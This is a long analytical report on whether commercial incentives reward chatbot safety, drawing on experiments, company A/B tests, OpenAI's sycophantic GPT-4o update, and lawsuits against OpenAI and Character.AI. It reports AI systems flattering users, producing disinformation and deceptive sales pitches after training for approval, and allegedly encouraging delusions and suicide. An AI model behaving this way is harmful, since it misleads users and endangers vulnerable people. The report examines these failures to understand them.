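| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most of the changes were small in absolute terms, although the relative increases sound alarming (disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled). Out of 1,000 comparisons, Llama's trained sales pitches won about 59 more than an even split, but only about three more pitches per 1,000 contained a detected falsehood. Most of the extra sales must therefore have come from something else, such as better writing. A filter that blocked the false pitches would probably have cost this seller very little.

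The trade-off looks worse on social media. After training, Qwen won about 75 more comparisons per 1,000 than an even split, and about 31 more posts per 1,000 contained disinformation. But Llama became both more popular and more truthful on the same task, so a model can gain popularity without becoming more deceptive. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won almost no extra comparisons, so training can introduce a fault that doesn't earn money.

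Simulated customers may be easier to fool than real ones, or may have different preferences. El and Zou checked one result with human judges, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive to people. It doesn't show how customers would react if they bought the case advertised as silicone and found that it wasn't.

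### What people say they want, and what they would pay

In an international survey by Coelho and Hale, which Naveed and Fain cite, people describing what they expected from AI mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Yet Naveed and Fain's own participants were least satisfied with the chatbot version that put accuracy first. Similarly, in one experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people said that emotional support mattered much less from an AI than from someone close to them, but in another, most chose the AI that made them feel understood.

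These responses may be consistent, because the surveys and experiments involved different participants, and someone can value truth in general while disliking a particular correction. Naveed and Fain's participants also couldn't see how the chatbot behaved in the accuracy tests. They discussed matters of opinion, where a chatbot that concedes looks open-minded. If they had seen it agree that a wrong medicine was safe, they might have rated it differently.

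People may also prefer a chatbot they wouldn't pay for. Voting on Chatbot Arena is free, and Cheng, Ibrahim, Naveed, De Freitas and their colleagues all paid their participants. To measure willingness to pay, researchers could offer people subscriptions that differ in price, speed and error rate, then estimate from their choices how much extra they would pay for fewer errors.

Some fixes would be profitable even if users paid only slightly more for them. An extra 1% on a $20 monthly subscription is 20 cents. Anthropic's 2026 filters would cost about 2.4 cents a month for someone who asks a small model fifty questions a day, so the extra 20 cents would cover them about eight times over. It would also cover them on a model five times as expensive to run.

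Buyers rarely know a chatbot's error rate when they subscribe, so an experiment that prints it beside the price may show a demand for safety that never turns into sales. Someone who tries two chatbots for an evening will notice which is friendlier and faster, but probably not which invents 2% of its facts and which invents 4%. Independent tests could help buyers compare error rates if the results were easy to understand. Without such tests, a company that spends money on accuracy depends on customers eventually noticing the improvement themselves.

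### Churn over months and rare harms

Flattery could raise or lower retention over a longer period. Suppose a chatbot assures someone that they were right to quarrel with their sister, and a month later the sister has stopped calling. The user might blame the chatbot and leave, or might talk to it more because they are lonelier. Three weeks is too short to find out which is more common, especially with a chatbot that forgets each conversation.

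Detecting small differences in churn also requires far more people than these experiments had. A trial needs about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in monthly churn from 3% to 4%. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 per group. A study of that size could miss this rise, even though it would leave a company with about 61% of its original users after a year instead of 69%.

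Rare harms are harder still to detect. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania, a study of 1,364 people would include about one case. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a flattering chatbot doubled this rate, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group and would have to check their conversations for signs of psychosis or mania.

Researchers also avoid the most dangerous situations. Cheng and colleagues asked about fairly minor conflicts to limit distress, and Naveed and Fain kept to topics that they considered harmless. Their results therefore show how ordinary people react to flattery about everyday matters, but provide little evidence about how someone who has stopped sleeping and believes they have made a world-changing discovery would react.

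## What happened when companies changed chatbots already in use

The longest of those experiments lasted three weeks and had about 340 people in each group. A company with a live product can watch tens of thousands of customers for a month without paying them to stay. Companies rarely publish such trials, but Chai Research and Meta have done so for their companion chatbots, and journalists have reconstructed parts of OpenAI's.

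### Companion chatbots trained to hold attention

Chai runs an app where people talk to invented characters. In early 2023, its chatbot was GPT-J, a free model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had trained further on novels. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made the chatbot more engaging without further training. A second, much smaller model learned from past conversations to predict how users would react to a reply. The chatbot then wrote four replies to every message, and the app showed only the one with the best predicted reaction.

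Chai tried three versions of the predictor, each on at least 10,000 new users, and compared them over thirty days with the chatbot on its own:

| What the small model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will write again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. Chai didn't publish its baseline retention rate, but if 10 of every 100 newcomers normally came back on day 30, 13 would have come back with the best version. Its lead over the plain chatbot kept growing during the month, so people showed no sign of tiring of it.

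If Chai had judged the versions by conversation length, it would have picked the one with the worst retention of the three. Users evidently came back for reasons other than those that kept them typing. A separate test on star ratings hints at those reasons. Steering away from one-star replies lengthened conversations by about 9%, while steering towards four-star replies lengthened them by only about 1%, which could have been chance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from removing bad replies, which is a fairly harmless way to keep customers. But Chai didn't measure users' wellbeing, so some of the extra retention could equally have come from unhealthy attachment.

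In one of Chai's side experiments, delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%. A filter that slows replies therefore loses a companion app some engagement even if it never blocks anything. A year later, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) reported trials in which a mixture of small models retained Chai's users better than GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model, so holding their attention evidently didn't require the most capable model.

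Meta has since done something similar on a far larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid reviewers chose the more engaging of two replies, and Meta trained the model towards their choices. It also used predictions of what real users would do, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

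Meta released eight of these versions after the characters' public launch in July 2024 and ran a seven-day A/B test of each. Seven of them increased both the number of days on which people used the characters, by up to 8.8%, and how heavily users engaged with them, by up to 19.4%.

Version 12 was the exception. A scoring model based on user conversations rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but a similar check on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. Version 12 had also begun to use far more emojis. Its users used it 2.9% less heavily, and Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a danger sign. A company can therefore lose engagement by training too crudely for approval, and it can find this out in a week. It then learns how to regain that engagement, which may or may not be good for the user.

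Meta's characters became easier to control as engagement rose. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Across all the versions, unnecessary refusals in conversations with real users fell from over 20% to under 5%. This fits the claim that customers reward controllability but doesn't test it, because most of the improvement in following instructions came before the public A/B tests began, and Meta was adding other attractions at the same time. One of these, letting the characters generate pictures on request, raised the number of days people used them by 1.7% on its own.

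Nie and colleagues report that automatic checks block unsafe messages, but they give no figures for flattery or dependence. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Lecturing also became less common, which probably explains some of the increase. It is unclear how much of the rest was undeserved agreement with users.

### The update that won its test

OpenAI made GPT-4o the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024. It had trained the model partly on users' choices between pairs of answers, and ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it were hardly better at science or reasoning, but visitors to Chatbot Arena loved them. The effect on daily use was also large, and one person who worked on the model called it a "wow" bump in an interview for *Sam Altman's sprint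 to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025).

Schechner and colleagues report that some employees had warned that relying too much on these choices could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept using these choices for later updates because the model was so popular.

In training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals that reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

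An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal counts a quarter as much as the main one, the candid answer wins by 0.825 to 0.8. If it counts half as much, the flattering answer wins by 1.0 to 0.95. An engineer who gives more weight to what people like can therefore reward flattery without meaning to, even if people like it only a bit more.

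This process produced HH, the variant that won the A/B test. Users preferred it and returned to it more often. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, also tried out each update by hand. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that its members thought HH prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly. The team opened an internal Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway, and all users had it by Friday 25 April.

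Vocal users noticed the flattery straight away. ChatGPT told one of them that a café serving soggy cereal had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the new model, HH. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day.

Users who had enjoyed HH lost it, and OpenAI gave up whatever extra daily use HH would have brought. OpenAI hasn't published how much extra use that was. Withdrawing HH did end a very public embarrassment for the company.

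However, the version OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained that the last couple of updates were too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because an older model would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. Public ridicule led OpenAI to remove the most obvious flattery within four days, but a milder form remained the default until August. This is roughly what we would expect if customers punish only the failures they can see.

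### Why OpenAI's tests didn't catch it

The A/B test had much the same weakness as the training because both relied on what users liked. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to win the test, whether it did so by being useful or by flattering users. The test confirmed that the training had worked, but OpenAI couldn't use it to check whether user approval was the right goal.

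OpenAI didn't measure sycophancy in any of the checks that decided whether a model launched. Its safety tests concentrated on deliberate misuse and some high-stakes subjects, such as suicide and health. The results of its general behaviour tests looked good. A method for measuring sycophancy already existed, since Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI had favourable numbers, but a few experts felt that something was off. It went with the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good, and to add tests for sycophancy. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead.

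People in the test liked HH, but the public hated it. Part of the reason may be that people enjoy being praised but find the same praise ridiculous when it is given to a stranger. Testers saw only their own conversations, but after the release people shared screenshots and competed to get the silliest compliment. The complaints also came from the most vocal users, so the quiet majority may have gone on liking HH. If so, OpenAI withdrew it because of the company's reputation and standards, rather than because customers were leaving.

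OpenAI describes the flattery as an accident, in which several changes that each looked helpful combined to weaken the main reward signal. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, said the standing instructions at launch also had unintended effects.

Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, tested in 2020 how the company's technology responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Lawyers for people suing OpenAI accuse the company of putting engagement before safety.

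These accounts can be reconciled. OpenAI probably didn't intend to release a model as flattering as HH, since it had recently listed sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid. But the dependence on users' approval had begun a year earlier and continued despite warnings from staff, so such an accident was becoming more likely with each update.

OpenAI also had some reason to doubt that heavier users were happier. With the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have turned to ChatGPT more. Either way, a company that treats a rise in heavy use as success will sometimes be including people who are doing badly.

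### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the charity Common Sense Media compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental-health problems. It gave advice suited to the particular condition, whereas GPT-4o tended to recommend a crisis line. GPT-5 still couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Schechner and colleagues report that a change to GPT-5, also in October, cut the rate of replies that broke OpenAI's mental-health guidelines by 65%.

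Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days Altman restored GPT-4o for subscribers, but not for free users.

Strangely for a safety fix, people who were attached to the more dangerous model, GPT-4o, could keep it by paying at least $20 a month. I would not read too much intention into that, because limiting GPT-4o to subscribers also kept it away from most users, and old models cost money to run. Still, subscribers who stayed with GPT-4o were paying partly to avoid the fix.

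The protests are poor evidence about the commercial cost of safety in general, because OpenAI changed the model's abilities and manner at the same time and also removed the option of using an older model. Some subscribers wanted GPT-4o for creative work and asked for time to adapt. OpenAI (2026) cites this and the model's warmth among its reasons for the reversal.

A more recent case suggests that people may object to losing almost any model they are used to. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the date in November 2026, fans of the model called the change painful and its replacement inferior. A company that withdraws a model for safety reasons will get the complaints that any withdrawal would bring, as well as some about safety.

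### Two code oranges and a code red

OpenAI declares a "code orange" when a problem is urgent enough to justify moving people from other work. It declared one over sycophancy in the spring of 2025 and another over growth that October.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and the goal in the attached memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Google's image generator, Nano Banana, had recently helped its Gemini app temporarily overtake ChatGPT at the top of the app store.

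Altman announced in the same month that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". He said ChatGPT could therefore be friendlier again and customers could choose its personality. He also promised erotic conversations for adults.

In December, Altman declared a code red and told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT, in particular through "better use of user signals". This type of data had made GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. Executives also overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the next model, GPT-5.2, before its release. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback against expert review and extensive testing, so it can make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

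That may be true. By then OpenAI had tests for sycophancy, which it had lacked in April, and a company can learn a lot about speed, clarity and mistakes from users' choices. But the sequence supports those who doubt that the market will pay for this kind of safety. OpenAI made its product safer, saw disappointing growth, blamed this partly on the safer version, and went back to the signals that had raised daily use before. It kept many of the protections, which suggests that commercial pressure affects how far a fix goes more than whether it happens.

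### Growth after GPT-5

If GPT-5's manner drove many people away, the loss should be visible in user numbers. ChatGPT's growth did slow that autumn. Most of the weekly figures below come from TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The last figure is the current total of 1.2 billion.

| Period | Weekly users | Average added per month | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
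| February to October 2025 | 400 to 800 million | 50 million | HH withdrawn; GPT-5 released |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 to 900 million | 25 million | Code orange and code red; stronger rivals |
| February to July 2026 | 900 million to about 1 billion | 20 million | GPT-4o retired; Pentagon deal |
| July to late 2026 | 1 to 1.2 billion | More than 45 million | Limit on free text chats lifted |

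The slowdown may have been sharper than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* puts ChatGPT's user total at nearly 800 million by August 2025, and Altman reported 800 million in October. If both are right, ChatGPT added hardly any users in the two months after GPT-5 came out. These are round numbers, though, and Epoch AI warned that the change might be noise.

PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, which summarises reporting by The Information, attributes the slower growth to the backlash against GPT-5 and to competition. Palazzolo and Drew, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*, report 910 million weekly users early in 2026, whereas OpenAI had hoped for a billion by the end of 2025. Even if that forecast was realistic, GPT-5's coldness explains only part of the 90 million shortfall, because other things also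 went wrong in those months.

There are two reasons to think GPT-5's less warm tone played a fairly small part in the slowdown of ChatGPT's growth. First, *ChatGPT’s mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use* (2025) reports estimates by the research firm Apptopia that growth in downloads of the app began to slow after April, four months before GPT-5. Second, OpenAI made the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, warmer in response to the complaints, yet growth didn't return to its old pace over the winter. It did so only after July 2026, when OpenAI also lifted its limit on free text chats.

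OpenAI has presumably run A/B tests of warmer and cooler versions of the same model, but it hasn't published the retention figures. Those figures would be stronger evidence than all of these totals and could settle the question.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now had the warmth people had missed.

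In internal meetings, officials gave another reason, saying the company had found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The lawyers suing OpenAI credit their lawsuits for the decision. Jay Edelson, who represents some of the plaintiffs, thinks the company should have acted much sooner. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had collected 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o.

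The figure of 0.1% makes GPT-4o look less popular than it was, because free users couldn't choose it and subscribers had to find it in a submenu for every new chat. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that it still had about 100,000 daily users, based on 100 million daily users of ChatGPT. The 100 million is probably too low, and To Vima suggests hundreds of thousands of GPT-4o users. If the 0.1% referred to everyone who used ChatGPT in a week, it would mean at most about 900,000 people. The range from 100,000 to 900,000 is equivalent to 0.2% to 1.8% of the roughly 50 million people who were paying for ChatGPT by July.

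This range lets us estimate the most OpenAI stood to lose. If all of these people cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would lose between $24 million and $216 million a year, or 0.1% to 0.9% of the $25 billion in revenue it expected for 2026. Some were on more expensive plans, which would raise the figure, but many surely stayed. Retiring the model was therefore cheap by February. It would have cost far more the previous August, when most people used GPT-4o and nobody had built a warmer replacement.

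Losing GPT-4o mattered much more to some users than $20 a month. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, credits the model with talking him out of a suicide attempt. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against its retirement. Altman had said the previous October that some users loved the model, while it was causing others harm they didn't want. OpenAI had no reliable way to offer it only to the first group.

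After GPT-4o's retirement, developers could still rent it, and some fans used this access to build their own versions. OpenAI planned to withdraw the oldest of the rentable versions on 23 October 2026, but others remained, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Eight months after the retirement, campaigners were asking OpenAI to publish the model's parameters so that anyone could run it. If OpenAI did so, it would permanently lose the ability to fix the model.

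ChatGPT's share of daily chatbot users in the United States fell after the retirement, from 45.3% in January to 38.1% in April, while Claude's rose from 1.5% to 13.1%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). The timing alone doesn't prove that safety fixes drive customers away, though the figures could be used to argue that.

It would be misleading to blame GPT-4o for the fall in ChatGPT's share. If 0.1% of ChatGPT's American users had left because of GPT-4o, its share would have fallen by about 0.05 percentage points, but it fell by 7.2. A more likely cause is OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon in late February. Bonifield (2026) reports in The Verge that uninstalls of ChatGPT were 413% higher in March than a year before, and 132% higher in April. Part of the April increase reflects a larger audience. Monthly users had grown by 78%, so uninstalls per user were up by roughly 30%.

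If the deal was the cause, these customers quickly punished a company for conduct they objected to. But their objection was to a contract in the news and had little to do with how the chatbot behaved. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI still had trouble keeping subscribers in April.

### Microsoft's limit on Bing conversations

Microsoft had similar trouble before OpenAI did. In February 2023, about a week after its launch, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist. From 17 February, Microsoft limited people to five exchanges with Bing per conversation and fifty per day. It said that very long conversations could confuse the underlying model, that most people found what they wanted within five exchanges, and that only about 1% of conversations ran to fifty messages or more.

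Microsoft's limit on the length of Bing chats made little difference to most users. It mainly affected people who liked talking to Bing for its own sake, and they complained loudly that Microsoft had ruined it. Anyone who needed many steps to solve a problem also had to start a new chat and explain everything again.

The limit may well have saved Microsoft money. A model processes the whole conversation again for each reply, so long conversations are disproportionately expensive. If each exchange takes 500 tokens, fifty exchanges in one conversation require the model to process about 640,000 tokens, while the same fifty split evenly across ten conversations require 75,000. Software that stores earlier work reduces this difference, but the limit was still a rare safety fix that was cheap to build and lowered running costs.

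Microsoft nevertheless raised the limit from five exchanges to six after four days, and to thirty by June. It evidently thought longer conversations were worth having once it had better control of the model. This is modest support for the idea that controllability has commercial value, since a chatbot is more useful if its provider can trust it in longer conversations.

We can't tell from usage figures how much the limit hurt Bing. Microsoft announced in early March that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, but most of them came for ordinary search. The company had also added a choice of conversational styles and was admitting people from a waiting list throughout, so the total could rise even if the limit drove some of the earlier testers away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the episode led OpenAI's staff to discuss whether a misaligned model might manipulate people.

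### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

In the same month, the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play. Users whose companion had been a romantic partner for months or years suddenly found that it changed the subject. Many had subscribed, at about $70 a year, largely for the role-play.

The change came within days of an order from Italy's data protection authority, which told Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data because of the risk to children. The authority could fine Luka up to €20 million. Other users had complained that their companions made unwanted sexual advances. Those users benefited from the change, and children who had got past the app's weak age checks presumably did too.

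Those who lost out from the change were more visible than those who gained. Reuters reported in March 2023 that Replika had about 250,000 paying subscribers. At $70 a year each, they would have brought in about $17.5 million annually. The possible fine was larger than a year of this revenue, but losing even a fifth of the subscribers would have cost Luka, Replika's maker, $3.5 million every year. By late March, Luka had reversed the change for people who had joined before 1 February. Those who joined later didn't get the feature, and Luka built a separate app for romance.

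*Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and other researchers, compared what users wrote on Reddit before and after the change. Many users felt that their companion's identity had been replaced, and those who did were more likely to mourn the old companion and think less of the new one. In further experiments, users reported feeling closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of other products.

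This explains why the change upset individual users so much. People are annoyed when a spreadsheet program loses a feature, but these users believed they had lost somebody. The study doesn't show how many subscribers left, however. People who post about their companion on Reddit are probably among the most attached, and those who mourned didn't necessarily cancel. Some may have stayed because they hoped the old companion would come back. The business survived, and Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) lists Replika among the apps with millions of active users.

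Luka's partial reversal also resembles what OpenAI did two years later, when it restored GPT-4o only for subscribers. Both companies reopened the riskier product to the users most likely to be attached to it, who were also the ones paying. Companies lose much less by making a fix before users become attached. Users who joined Replika in April 2023 faced the same restriction that had caused such grief in February, but they had no earlier companion to miss.

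## What unsafe chatbots have cost in courts, fines and insurance

Character.AI offered companions much like Replika's, but to far more people. It faced lawsuits over children's deaths and investigations by several states, and it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It was also losing so much money on computing that it would probably have failed even without the lawsuits, so its bankruptcy is weak evidence that unsafe chatbots are bad business.

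### Character.AI and its young users

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in November 2021. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). In 2024 both founders and dozens of employees went back to Google under a deal in which Google paid $2.7 billion.

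Many of the app's users were children. In September 2024 its interim chief executive told staff that growth had slowed partly because the school year had started, The Information reported. By March 2025 people had opened more than 21.6 million accounts in the United States, over 2.1 million of them with a stated age under 18. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) takes these figures from a court notice by state attorneys general. The true number of children was probably higher, because the company relied largely on the date of birth people entered.

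One of these children was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after a long romantic and sexual exchange with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) accused the company of designing chatbots to replace children's real relationships and keep them "endlessly engaged". In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. The ruling mattered to other chatbot companies because a successful free speech defence could have ended such cases before they reached a jury.

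Other families sued. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several of the cases, including those over the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The companies did not disclose the amounts.

The settlements did not stop states from taking new action against Character.AI. Kentucky sued the next day, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the first such case by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company put engagement before children's wellbeing and offered characters from *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

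### The ban on open-ended chat

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then reduced the limit until the ban took full effect on 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company attributed the change at least partly to questions from regulators.

The ban may have saved money in the short run. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users and spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, or 50 cents per user. Even in its best month, it brought in about 27 cents per user. If a tenth of its users were children, with the same average revenue and computing costs as other users, losing all of them would have cut revenue by about $500,000 a month and computing costs by about $1 million. Children probably subscribe less often than adults, which would make the saving larger.

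A safety fix that drives users away does less harm to a company that loses money on its average user than to one whose users are profitable. Still, a start-up doesn't usually want to shrink. Its investors hope that unprofitable teenagers will eventually become subscribers and that computing will get cheaper. The ban removed some of that hope.

The ban also came too late to help with the lawsuits the company already faced. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* pointed out that these were likely to continue, because changing the product reduces only future injuries. Garcia called the plan to verify ages "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work. The attorneys general later complained that the ban covered only children whom the company correctly identified, that users could get around it, and that it didn't apply to a feature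 called Stories. It was also voluntary, so a new owner could drop it.

### Why the company failed

Colin Adams, chief executive by the time of the bankruptcy, described the company's finances in a court declaration. The technology news site 404 Media reported the main figures, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarises them. The 2026 costs below are monthly averages for January to August.

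| | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, 2026 | 2.5 |
| Subscription revenue, best month | 2.8 |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | 5.3 |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

In 2025, Character.AI's monthly computing bill was nearly twice its highest monthly revenue ever. The company cut the bill by renting cheaper chips and adapting free models instead of building its own, and it added ads in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. But computing and salaries still cost $9.5 million a month in 2026, so it would have lost at least $4.2 million a month even with no legal fees and record revenue every month.

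The same figures give a rough upper limit on its legal costs. Monthly revenue was at most $5.3 million and the monthly loss at most $9 million, so total spending was at most about $14.3 million a month. After computing and salaries, that leaves $4.8 million for everything else, including lawyers, marketing and rent. Legal costs could account for up to about half of the loss, though the real share was probably smaller because revenue was usually below its peak. This estimate excludes any claims the company had yet to pay.

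In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". According to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), the company says in its court filings that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them. The figures support this account, although a bankrupt company has some reason to blame costs that the whole industry shares.

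Losing young users was probably the least important of the three causes. In 2025 the company had annualised revenue of about $30 million, or $2.5 million a month, and hoped to raise that to $50 million by the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Revenue in its best month was well above either rate, so it probably peaked around the time of the ban or later. Companion apps as a whole earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years before, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026), so demand for them wasn't collapsing either.

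The lawsuits may have done most of their damage by scaring off investors and buyers. Many AI companies lose money for years and depend on investors to survive. Character.AI's banker contacted 28 potential buyers and got one offer, which was unusable, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*. The banker blamed the lawsuits and regulators for the lack of interest. Character.AI loses $8 million a month, so it would be hard to sell anyway. But investors can estimate how fast computing costs will fall much more easily than how much a jury will award parents whose child has died.

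### What the buyers paid for

Disney, which had demanded in 2025 that Character.AI stop using its characters, agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's technology. It budgeted $180 million for the company's staff (Rijo, 2026, *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company*). By the time Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 66 of its 86 employees had gone to Disney (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). Disney's licence excluded the app, the finished models and the users' conversations, which were the parts most likely to cause legal trouble. This split in spending doesn't prove that Disney was avoiding legal risk, because skilled AI engineers are expensive everywhere.

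The app itself went to Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. It opened with an offer of $10 million, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). It won the auction with a bid of over $32 million (Character.ai, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), of which about $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). Together with Disney's licence, the sale raises about $52 million, roughly 5% of Character.ai's value in 2023. A court hearing on both deals is due on 7 and 8 December.

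Bidders may have come forward at this point partly because an American court can usually sell a bankrupt company's assets free of most old claims, so the buyer gets the app without the lawsuits. People with those claims have to share whatever money remains with the company's other creditors. Bankruptcy thus limits how much of the harm a company pays for, and small companies reach that limit quickly. A founder who expects either to become rich or to go bankrupt has less reason to pay for a safety fix that mainly prevents enormous claims.

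The new owner could also make the chatbot less safe. Forty-two attorneys general moved to block the sale because of children's private data. They want any buyer to verify ages more reliably than by asking for a birthday, restrict children's open-ended chats, and remove characters that claim to be therapists or doctors. The company says no under-18 accounts will go to the buyer and Smirks and Pangs is committed to high safety standards. But if Character.AI recorded many children as adults, their accounts will probably go to the buyer too.

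### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI can afford lawsuits that would ruin a start-up. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide that April, filed the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT. They accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too quickly and designing it to create dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its rules by getting around its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

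Seven more suits followed on one day that November. Four concerned suicides. The other three came from people who said that ChatGPT had driven them into delusions or a breakdown, including Allan Brooks, the recruiter who wrongly believed he had discovered a formula. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his belief that she was plotting against him.

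The Adams case is unusual because the victim wasn't the user. She had no contract with OpenAI and couldn't protect herself by choosing another chatbot. If courts regularly award damages in such cases, companies will have to pay for part of the harm their chatbots cause to people who don't use them. But the plaintiffs' lawyers have to prove that ChatGPT's messages contributed to the killing, and a defendant can always point to the user's illness. Proving the product's role is easier here than with most products because the long written record preserves everything the chatbot told the user.

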